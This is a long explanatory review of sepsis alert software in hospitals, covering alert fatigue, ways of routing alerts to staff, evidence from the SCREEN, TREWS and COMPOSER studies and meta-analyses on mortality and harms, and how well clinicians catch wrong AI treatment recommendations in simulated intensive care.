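| All steps delivered on time | 22.7% | 17.1% |
| Died within 28 days | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| Antibiotics stopped within 48 hours | 35.1% | 33.4% |
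| No microbe found in any culture | 69.0% | 68.2% |

The pages helped only a little. For about every 18 patients the hospital sent pages for, one more received complete care, and more than three quarters of the patients still did not get every step on time. Some of the delay came after doctors had placed their orders. In the paged group, doctors ordered everything on time for 198 patients, but only 152 received everything on time. Software that placed the orders itself would not have closed that gap, because someone still has to draw the blood and give the drug.

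Mortality was almost the same in both groups, but the trial was too small to detect a modest difference. The groups alternated by whole weeks, so staff could have worked out which group patients were in more easily than if each patient had been assigned separately.

Doctors found a microbe in cultures from only about 31% of these patients. According to the 2026 guideline panel, they eventually identify one in 60–70% of patients with sepsis. A negative culture does not rule out sepsis, but doctors also stopped the antibiotics within two days in a third of cases, which suggests that many patients did not have a bacterial infection. Leisman told Medicom, in its conference report *Can information technology improve guideline adherence in sepsis care*, that the results show how hard it is to select the right patients.

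A clinician had judged these patients likely to have sepsis, so a program that skipped that judgement would probably choose patients less accurately. Their care was running late, perhaps because some doctors were busy and others had begun to doubt the diagnosis.

### How alert fatigue arises

Alert fatigue means that clinicians pay less attention to alerts, and respond to them less, when many are false or unhelpful. Sepsis software would be expected to cause it because it raises many alerts, most of them are false, and many of the correct ones concern patients already being treated.

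In the Penn State survey, 50 of the 80 trainees who were familiar with the alert (62.5%) said that excessive alerting caused fatigue. Hijjawi and Ssentongo asked the 67 who found the alert or the advisor unhelpful why. About 75% said the alert fired for patients who did not have sepsis, and 69% said it fired for patients already being treated for it. A third of the 80 also reported that nurses contacted them about an alert, so they could be notified about the same patient twice. Only 14% of the trainees invited took part, and those annoyed by the alert may have been more likely to respond.

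Hospital data support the complaint about redundant alerts. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis*, by Shimabukuro, Kangelaris and colleagues, covers 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis at the University of California, San Francisco. For 22% of them, the alert fired after a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Patients whose alert came before the order received antibiotics a median of 0.9 hours later than the others. An alert is more likely to come after the order when the doctor acts quickly, so this difference doesn't show that the alert delayed treatment, but it gives no sign that the alert sped it up either.

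A doctor who has learned that about six in seven alerts are false can reasonably expect the next one to be false too, but she may then give a true alert the same five seconds as the others. Sometimes the alerts burden staff so much that the hospital switches the system off. The trade publication EHRIntelligence reported that the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the Covid-19 pandemic, after nurses said there were too many.

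Hospitals often put up with this volume because they fear a missed case more than a false alarm. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including seven who design, approve or maintain alerts. Some of the seven described colleagues who didn't trust doctors to do the right thing without a pop-up, or who worried about being cited by inspectors. One said that an alert that users accept 20% of the time is "really good". The clinicians who receive the alerts judged them by whether they learned anything from them. One said of the sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

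### Measuring fatigue

Researchers mostly report override rates, acceptance rates or the number of alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that override rates for drug interaction alerts range from 49% to 96% across health systems. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a major health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts in 2023. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* describes a trial in which a large academic health system attached a short lesson on sepsis care to its alert. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but staff opened the lesson 30 times, and the trial found no reduction in antibiotic delay.

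None of these rates can show that fatigue is the cause. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Only one set out how to measure fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate, the figure that matters most for patients.

Ray and colleagues explain that the right fix depends on the pattern of overrides. If staff override every kind of alert at a similarly high rate, they have probably stopped reading them, and fewer or more specific alerts may help. If they wrongly override mainly one kind, they may be misjudging that risk, or the alert may be badly designed. In that case, cutting alerts would do little good and could remove some that patients need.

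A better test of fatigue is whether the same staff respond less as they receive more alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and felt less vigilant, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports. It also measured them at only one point in time, so busier wards could explain some of the difference.

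Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline. A hospital would record how often staff respond correctly when the alert is new, then keep checking for months. The sepsis studies in Sydney, Qatar and San Francisco each give one overall figure, so they don't show whether staff grew tired of the alerts or never found them useful. Plenty of testimony makes alert fatigue in sepsis care reasonable to suspect, but few studies have measured it directly.

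### Sending alerts to someone with time to answer

One remedy is to have a nurse or a separate team handle the alerts, so that the treating doctor hears only about patients who seem to need her. The best-known example is Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes its model, which estimates every hour how likely a patient is to meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. The estimates appear in a web application instead of as pop-ups in the chart. A rapid response nurse watches the application and phones the emergency doctor about patients at risk, and the doctor decides what to do.

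*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke introduced the system. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, reports that on an average day of the six-month pilot, 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk. One nurse could plausibly keep up with that number. A flag at Duke is also much more likely to be right than one at a hospital where sepsis is less common, because more than 20% of adults admitted through Duke's emergency department develop sepsis, by Duke's own definition.

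It is less clear whether Sepsis Watch improved care. The review reports that it improved compliance with the sepsis bundle, but the figures given, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, are from before the launch.

Data from a Brazilian hospital, where alerts went through a telephone service to nurses' phones, give a rough measure of how much work such a filter can save doctors. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* reports an average of 9.4 alerts a day, with one medical evaluation for every five alerts and one sepsis diagnosis for every 4.1 patients evaluated. Without the filter, doctors would have had to answer about 20 alerts for each case they diagnosed. These ratios do not show how many true cases the filter removed, and a nurse who screens alerts all day could also develop alert fatigue.

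Alerts can also go to a pharmacist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which a warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. This is stronger evidence than the Duke pilot, but the hospital introduced the flag and the message together, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. In England, Honeyford and colleagues found that alerts worked better where an outreach team could respond at any hour and where staff did not have several competing alert systems.

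Columbia University tested who should receive a sepsis alert in two completed trials. The trials randomly assigned patients to an alert for the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* covers the emergency department, and *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for inpatients* covers the wards. Their results should help settle whether alerting two people is better than alerting one.

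Tiered alerts reserve the strongest warning for the patients at highest risk. A hospital in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, uses one alert at triage, based on vital signs and a nurse's questions, and another for doctors, based on the Epic model. *Impact of a Sepsis Quality Improvement Initiative on Clinical and Operational Outcomes* describes how a blood test can then sort patients into sepsis unlikely, possible or probable. The design matches the guideline's categories and lets staff stop early when sepsis looks unlikely. Evidence for tiering in general is limited and consists mainly of single-hospital studies showing that it is feasible.

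Another approach is to contact staff only when a step in care is missing. Massachusetts General piloted such pages in its emergency department before rolling them out there. During the rollout, the software monitored 711 visits in which sepsis seemed likely and sent pages in 272 of them. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* reports that staff completed the missing step after 38% of the pages. The trial's comparison group suggests that some of those steps would have happened anyway.

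### Automate the next step, or make alerts worth answering

Slow responses to alerts can mean that the software could take the next step itself, if the warnings turn out to be true. But if staff are right to ignore most warnings, the hospital should fix the alerts before giving the software more to do.

Some clinicians already favour a little automation. In Khan and Schnipper's interviews, one clinician said the best alerts bring up the order, ready to sign. Another asked why a doctor has to order antiseptic wipes for a patient with a central line when a nurse could do it. Both examples save clicks on easy or low-risk decisions, and neither clinician proposed that software start antibiotics.

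If each patient's first alert had automatically triggered a blood culture, the Sydney hospital would have taken cultures from 3,413 more patients, or about six a day. Of these, 257 had sepsis, or about one in 13. A hospital might accept that rate for a blood test. If the first alert had started antibiotics instead, 3,615 of the 4,092 patients would have received them without ever being diagnosed with sepsis.

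Some staff feedback favors improving the alerts. At Penn State, 88% of the 67 dissatisfied trainees supported a plan to switch the alert off temporarily, but just over half of all respondents agreed that a well-designed tool could improve care. Respondents asked for a less intrusive format and a way to record that the patient is already being treated. The clinicians at Brigham and Women's were willing to accept false alarms for a condition as serious as sepsis, but wanted the software to account for what they had already charted, such as a patient's normally low blood pressure.

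Better design can remove redundant alerts, but most of the remaining alerts will still be false because sepsis is rare. An alert that is wrong three times out of four may still be worth answering if a nurse can check it in two minutes.

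## Whether alerts save lives, and the harm they do

A two-minute check on a patient is worth a nurse's time if it makes the patient more likely to survive, but accuracy figures can't show whether it does. A correct alert doesn't help a patient whom doctors are already treating, and getting antibiotics sooner doesn't help one whose low blood pressure comes from a failing heart. The best way to find out is to turn alerts on for a random subset of patients and compare death rates between those with alerts and those without.

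One randomized trial of alerts included tens of thousands of patients, but it ran during a pandemic and its result is hard to interpret. The better-known claims for the benefits of machine-learning alerts come from non-randomized studies.

### The SCREEN trial

The SCREEN trial ran on 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia from October 2019 to July 2021. Yaseen Arabi of King Abdulaziz Medical City in Riyadh and his colleagues published the results in JAMA, online in December 2024 and in print in March 2025. Critical Care Reviews, which appraises intensive care trials, has the full figures.

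The alert used the quick SOFA score, or qSOFA, which counts three signs that need no blood test: fast breathing, low systolic blood pressure and an altered mental state. The software raised an alert if a patient showed at least two of them within 12 hours. This involved no machine learning, and a nurse could calculate the score by hand, so SCREEN tests alerting in general and gives little information about AI.

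The software ran on every ward from the start, at first with all alerts silent. Wards then switched to visible alerts in random order, five at each step, until all of them had made the change. This stepped-wedge design suits a hospital group that plans to introduce something everywhere, because the rollout can serve as the experiment.

*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* defines the intervention as the alert together with training, audit and feedback. A dashboard showed managers how many alerts each ward had acknowledged and how quickly, with targets of 15 minutes for nurses and 30 for doctors, and the ward teams received a report every two weeks. SCREEN therefore can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of these other measures.

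When alerts were visible, nurses acknowledged them for 73% of patients and doctors for 72%. On the silent wards, nurses still acknowledged alerts for 12% of patients and doctors for 13%, probably because some patients moved to a ward with visible alerts or were still in hospital when their own ward switched to them. The alerts changed treatment less. In the 12 hours after an alert, 14.2% of patients on the visible wards had a lactate test, compared with 10.3% on the silent wards, and 14.4% received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8%.

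The main outcome was death in hospital within 90 days of admission to the ward. Of the 29,442 patients admitted to wards with visible alerts, 937 (3.2%) died, compared with 961 (3.1%) of the 30,613 admitted to wards with silent alerts. But after statistical adjustment, the relative risk of death was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93), meaning that patients on the visible wards were about 15% less likely to die than similar patients on the silent ones. HealthDay's news report *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) gave the adjusted figure.

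### How both results can be true

In a stepped-wedge trial, patients with visible alerts mostly come later than patients with silent alerts. If hospital patients become sicker during the trial, the visible-alert group will look worse for reasons unrelated to the alerts.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose visible alerts cut deaths by 15%, and a pandemic surge halfway through the trial raises every patient's risk of death by 50%.

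| | Silent alerts | Visible alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 280 deaths in 14,000 (2.0%) | 102 deaths in 6,000 (1.7%) |
| During the surge | 180 deaths in 6,000 (3.0%) | 357 deaths in 14,000 (2.55%) |
| Whole trial | 460 deaths in 20,000 (2.3%) | 459 deaths in 20,000 (2.3%) |

Within each period, the patients with visible alerts do better. Over the whole trial the benefit disappears, because more of those patients arrived when the risk was higher. An adjusted analysis is meant to correct for this by comparing patients within the same period.

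SCREEN's groups did differ in this way. In the visible group, 11.8% of patients had Covid-19 at admission and 22.7% had weakened immune systems, compared with 5.2% and 15.8% in the silent group. SCREEN had predicted in its analysis plan that wards set aside for Covid-19 would be over-represented in the visible group. Some adjustment was therefore necessary, and the crude figures alone don't show that the alerts failed.

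But the estimated benefit now depends on the adjustment being right. In the invented example, if the surge had not raised the risk of death, the equal totals would mean that the alerts did nothing. Overestimating how dangerous the later months were makes the alerts look more beneficial than they were, and underestimating it makes them look less beneficial. No ward had visible alerts in the first period of SCREEN and every ward had them in the last, so wards with and without alerts can't be compared within either period.

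The planned model adjusts for the hospital and whether a ward was a Covid-19 ward, and allows for variation between wards and periods, but its listed adjustments don't include patients' own illnesses. Doctors also became better at treating Covid-19 during those months, which would have lowered the death rate late in the trial with or without alerts. The hospitals turned some wards into intensive care units, and the researchers had to leave those months out.

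A rough calculation also makes the 15% look large. In the hospitals' records from the year before the trial, 18.3% of patients met the criteria for an alert, and they accounted for a little under half of all deaths. If an alert can help only the patient it concerns, as the planners assumed, deaths among these patients would have to fall by about 31% to cut total deaths by 15%. Even a 7% overall reduction, the weak end of the confidence interval, would require a fall of about 15% among them. Yet lactate tests after an alert rose by only four percentage points and fluids by less than eight. Over the whole ward stay, blood cultures rose by ten points among alerted patients and new antibiotics by nine. The training and closer monitoring by nurses may have helped in ways that these measures don't capture.

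SCREEN is still the best evidence that sepsis alerts save lives, because wards started using them at randomly assigned times. But the benefit appeared only after statistical adjustment, and the pandemic disrupted the trial, so the evidence is weaker than you would expect from a trial of 60,055 patients.

### Harms in the same trial

Before SCREEN, few researchers had looked for harm. *Diagnostic accuracy and effectiveness of automated electronic sepsis alert systems*, an earlier systematic review, found hardly any data on how false alerts affect patients. SCREEN tracked several possible harms, and some became more common.

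| Outcome | Visible alerts | Silent alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Vasopressor treatment | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
| New kidney replacement therapy | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
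| "Code blue" emergency call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |

The first two ratios are relative risks and the others are odds ratios, which are nearly equal when an outcome is this rare. Taken at face value, they mean that for every 1,000 patients admitted to a ward with visible alerts, about five fewer died, about seven more started dialysis or a similar treatment, and one or two more caught *C. difficile*.

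*C. difficile* is a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics have killed off other gut bacteria. Across all patients, the two groups spent almost the same number of days without antibiotics (83.8 and 83.9 of the first 90), and resistant bacteria, which antibiotics also encourage, became slightly less common. Both findings count against the obvious explanation that alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics, although alerted patients on the visible wards were more likely to start one. The alerts may have changed which patients got antibiotics, or which drugs they got, without changing the total much.

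The increase in kidney replacement therapy is harder to explain. Covid-19 can damage the kidneys, and more than twice as many patients in the group with visible alerts had it. If the alerts did save lives, some of the survivors may have lived long enough to need dialysis. The summary *electronic sepsis screening and mortality* cautions that the increase in emergency calls may not reflect more cardiac arrests. Nurses who have just had sepsis training may call for help sooner.

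The estimates of these harms come from the same wards and months as the estimated fall in deaths, and use the same kind of adjustment. A hospital that accepts the benefit therefore has no good reason to dismiss the harms as an effect of the pandemic.

### What TREWS showed at Johns Hopkins

Five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area have used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning system developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians' feedback led the developers of one hospital's version to make it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone. The clinician can then open a page showing the system's analysis and record whether she thinks the patient has sepsis.

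Clinicians used TREWS, a sepsis alert system, far more than is normal for such systems. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, a preprint by Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), covers 469,419 hospital encounters over two years. TREWS flagged 31,591 of them (6.7%) and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. A doctor or other senior clinician recorded an evaluation for 73% of the flagged patients within three hours, and eventually for 89%. Elsewhere, by the team's account, clinicians typically respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts. Clinicians using TREWS confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated. Suchi Saria, one of the two senior researchers, also works with the company Bayesian Health, so she may have an interest in the system's success.

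Henry and colleagues suggest that the response rate was high partly because there were few alerts. In line with this, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if there had been many in the previous 24 hours. This is a more direct sign of alert fatigue than the override rates that most hospitals report, although days with many alerts are usually also busy, so workload may explain some of the delay.

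The claim that TREWS saves lives comes from a 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues at the same hospitals. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, they analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative difference of 18.7%.

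Some news reports took this to mean that TREWS cut sepsis deaths by nearly 20%. Medical reviews have made the same mistake. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* states that introducing TREWS "led to" lower mortality among patients with a prompt response, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality. But the study compared patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert promptly with patients whose clinicians did not. TREWS had flagged all of them, and nobody randomised which patients got a prompt confirmation. Measuring the effect of TREWS itself would require a comparison group of patients without it.

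Clinicians' reasons for confirming some alerts and not others could themselves affect survival. Henry and colleagues studied 2,463 patients with sepsis who were evaluated promptly and then received antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died or moved to another hospital. Clinicians had dismissed the alert for 712 of them (29%), more often when key symptoms were absent, when the patient was very ill in other ways, and on evening and night shifts. A patient who is gravely ill with something else, at night, may be more likely to die however quickly clinicians answer the alert.

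Adams and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, but a record can't show everything that makes a doctor suspect sepsis. Some of the doctors who confirmed the alert promptly would probably have treated promptly without TREWS. For reasons like these, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates the study at serious risk of bias, the worst rating it gives any of its non-randomised studies.

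The same problem affects the finding about speed. Among patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. A doctor who has recorded that a patient has sepsis is likely to order an antibiotic sooner than one who has recorded that the patient does not.

### Before-and-after results

The study of COMPOSER, a deep-learning system, comes closer to a fair test because researchers compared periods with and without the alert at two emergency departments of the University of California, San Diego. COMPOSER gives no prediction when a patient's data differ too much from its training data, which reduces false alarms. Alerts go to a nurse, who has to acknowledge them and can call the doctor. Each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month, and one alert in five was correct.

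The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis. After the hospitals switched COMPOSER on, the death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model had projected from earlier trends, a relative fall of 17%. The confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 3.5 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The share of patients who received the full sepsis bundle was also 5 percentage points higher. The study had no comparison hospital over the same months, so the estimates would include the effect of anything else that improved sepsis care at the time. Patients got antibiotics sooner only when a nurse had acknowledged the alert and indicated that she would tell the doctor at once, which is some evidence that the alerts helped.

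A larger study had comparison hospitals, but it tested a system that looks for deterioration of any kind, the Advance Alert Monitor. The system scores patients on general wards every hour. Specially trained nurses review the scores remotely and phone the hospital's rapid response team when they are worried. One American health system introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in stages, so researchers could compare patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals that had it with those at hospitals still waiting for it. Among 43,949 such hospital stays, the adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the programme was running. But the hospitals did not start in random order, and the first to start may have been the best prepared. The programme also added a team of nurses whose only job was to deal with the scores, and most hospitals with a sepsis pop-up don't have such a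 team.

Evidence on simpler early-warning scores is no clearer. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews, describes mixed effects on mortality, mostly from non-randomized studies.

### Smaller randomised trials

Two randomised trials have tested machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency departments. One, at a hospital in Thailand, assigned whole shifts to either a machine-learning alert or another alert system and analysed 574 patients with sepsis. On shifts with the machine-learning alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% on the others. There was little delay to remove, since the median time to antibiotics was already 50 minutes on the other shifts, compared with 46 minutes with the machine-learning alert.

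Reviewers disagree about what the alert in the Thai trial was compared with. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, say the comparison was standard care, while *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a conventional alert based on fixed rules. If the second account is right, the trial shows what machine learning adds to a rule-based alert, and the effect of having any alert rather than none could be larger.

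The other trial is the American one that paired a warning flag with a message to a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner and did better on an outcome that combines survival with recovery. By day 28, they had spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. This is probably the most encouraging randomised result for a machine-learning sepsis alert, but it comes from a single hospital.

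*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* searched for studies up to the end of May 2026. It includes only these two randomised trials of AI sepsis alerts, and neither dates from 2025 or 2026.

Other studies found no effect on deaths. An American emergency department introduced a computerised alert in 2009 and compared almost 5,800 patients treated before and after. Staff measured lactate more often, but mortality did not improve. Death rates were also nearly identical between groups in the paging trial at Massachusetts General.

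### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which helps when each is too small to detect a difference in deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) covers 22 studies with 19,580 patients. The 18 studies that reported deaths give a combined relative risk of 0.81 (0.71 to 0.91), or about a fifth fewer deaths with an alert system.

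Only one of the 22 studies was a randomised trial. Most compared a hospital before and after it introduced an alert, and hospitals tend to introduce alerts while also trying to improve sepsis care in other ways. Most of the alerts also came with treatment instructions, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. In ten of the studies the alert was not electronic, and staff raised it by other means, such as a loudspeaker announcement in the department. Electronic alerts were associated with 22% fewer deaths and the others with 14% fewer, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference is only weak evidence that electronic alerts work better.

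Kim and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses with conflicting results. One pooled 36 studies and found 29% fewer deaths, while the other pooled 16 and found no significant difference.

*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled only randomised trials. The seven trials included 3,409 patients with sepsis and gave an odds ratio for death of 0.84. This is close to the estimate from the observational studies, but the confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 1.18, so the trials are compatible with a large benefit or some harm. Patients in the alert groups got antibiotics only about five minutes sooner on average. If alerts work by speeding up treatment, five minutes is too little to explain a fall of about 15% in deaths.

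Ein Alshaeba and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to recommend screening for sepsis and that guidelines should be reconsidered. Their search ended in June 2024, before SCREEN was published. SCREEN somewhat strengthens the case for screening, but its adjusted result would dominate any new pooled estimate, which would then share that result's problems.

A well-run alert programme probably prevents some deaths. Most estimates of the reduction in deaths fall between 15% and 20%, but the studies have weaknesses that tend to exaggerate the benefit, so the true figure is probably lower.

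### Every alert in these studies went to a person

None of these studies tested software that treats patients. In SCREEN, the alert instructed the nurse to notify a doctor, and the treating team decided what to do. TREWS requested a clinician's judgment, and COMPOSER relied on a nurse to pass the message on. Any benefit came from the software and clinicians together, so the studies don't show that software acting alone would bring the same benefit faster.

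The TREWS data give an idea of what the clinician contributes. The table combines figures from Henry and colleagues for patients whose alert someone evaluated. The numbers in the second row are approximate.

| | Had sepsis | Did not have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Clinician did not confirm it | 2,200 | 15,400 |

About 27% of the evaluated patients had sepsis, compared with 51% of those whose alert a clinician confirmed. If TREWS had started antibiotics by itself, it would also have treated the patients whose alerts clinicians did not confirm. About 15,400 of these patients did not have sepsis. About 2,200 did, and some of them might have received antibiotics earlier.

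The table probably makes the clinicians look slightly more accurate than they were. If a doctor's diagnosis and treatment influenced whether a patient later counted as having sepsis, a confirmed alert was more likely to turn out right. On the other hand, some of the 2,200 may not have had sepsis yet when the clinician looked, and others may have got antibiotics from a doctor who never updated her answer.

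In SCREEN, *C. difficile* infections rose even though doctors declined to treat in many cases. If the alerts caused that rise, software that gave antibiotics for every alert would probably cause a larger one. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a risk score may prompt a clinician to reassess a patient or consider a lactate test, but should not automatically start antibiotics, fluids or vasopressors. That is a judgement from a literature review, and no trial has compared the two approaches.

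Such a trial would have to use the same alert software for every patient and randomly assign whether a clinician must approve the next step. A lactate test would be a sensible first step to automate. On the SCREEN wards where alerts were visible, only one in seven patients with an alert had the test within the next 12 hours, so ordering it automatically would change care for most of them at little risk. The trial could then measure whether the extra results led clinicians to treat sepsis earlier.

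## How well clinicians catch a system's mistakes

A clinician's approval makes treatment safer only if she stops the wrong orders and lets the right ones through. Researchers have tested this mainly with simulated patients and written cases, and the results vary widely. In one experiment, intensive care doctors stopped five out of six dangerous doses. In another, even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

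### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the software orders two litres of fluid at 3 a.m. for a woman on the surgical ward whose blood pressure is low because her heart is failing. To prevent harm, the doctor on call has to notice that the order may be wrong. She needs information the software lacks, such as the sound of fluid in the patient's lungs, and enough time to go and listen. She also needs the authority to refuse the order. If she lacks any of these, requiring her approval delays treatment and does little to protect the patient.

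Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or its silence instead of checking for oneself, makes a system's mistakes harder to catch. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the software did not prompt her.

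Signing the order for fluid would be an error of commission. An error of omission might involve the man in the next bed, who is newly confused but whose score is below the alert threshold. A doctor who would otherwise have worried about him may be reassured by the lack of an alert. Approval and veto can't protect him, because the software has proposed nothing. This could affect many patients, since version 2 of the Epic model missed more than a third of the sepsis cases at Tufts. Most experiments on automation bias in medicine have tested wrong advice, so much less is known about the effect of missing alerts.

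### Extreme doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) ran the most realistic test in sepsis care, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an AI system.

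Each doctor saw six recommendations, four safe and two unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if the system were about to give it automatically, which is the decision a human on the loop has to make.

| | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
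|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the dose | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor would let it go ahead | 17% | 71% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion | 57% | 36% |

The study's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. That figure includes doctors who would have let the dose go ahead but asked for a second opinion, because the study assumed a senior colleague would probably have stopped it. If the software had already started the drug, the patient would have received the wrong dose until that colleague answered.

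The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which matters more when unsafe ones are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Stopping a safe dose doesn't necessarily harm the patient, since the doctor can give a different one, but it uses some of the time automation was meant to save.

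Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. Compared with safe advice, unsafe advice led them to look at the AI screen 37% more, but not to look back at the chart, monitor or mannequin any more. They had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they may have recognised the unsafe dose by comparing it with their own. This works well for extreme doses, the only unsafe doses in the study. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using only extreme doses may have overestimated how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. A moderately wrong dose would be harder to catch because it looks reasonable until someone rereads the chart.

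Doctors can also be talked out of a correct refusal. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, so junior doctors' review depends more on having someone to consult.

### Doctors who follow part of the advice

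Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* that many clinicians neither accept nor reject a recommendation as a whole, although approval screens are usually designed as if they did one or the other. The researchers asked 24 intensive care clinicians at an American hospital group to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from real records. For three of the patients, the clinicians also saw advice from a version of the AI Clinician, at moments when that advice differed from what doctors usually did.

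Seven clinicians never let the advice influence them. Three either followed it completely or overrode it, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve took some parts of a recommendation and changed or postponed others, which the researchers called negotiating. One of them agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give some too. These twelve followed the advice on fluid or on vasopressors, but not both, in 14 of their 36 decisions.

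A hospital that wants useful review should therefore let clinicians edit an order as well as sign or reject it, but edited orders are harder to evaluate. The AI Clinician estimates how patients do on a combination of fluid and vasopressor, and that estimate may not hold for a patient who gets only part of it.

Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound or a check of whether raising the patient's legs improves blood pressure. Access to this information is the strongest reason to expect a reviewer to catch errors that better software would still make. It applies only if the reviewer goes to the patient, because a doctor who approves orders from another floor sees little that the software has not already used.

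*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that tested whether editing improves the advice. The researchers gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six difficult sepsis cases each. For all but one case, the physicians had advice from a real model, in one of three formats assigned at random. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the model's advice.

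| Advice shown | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

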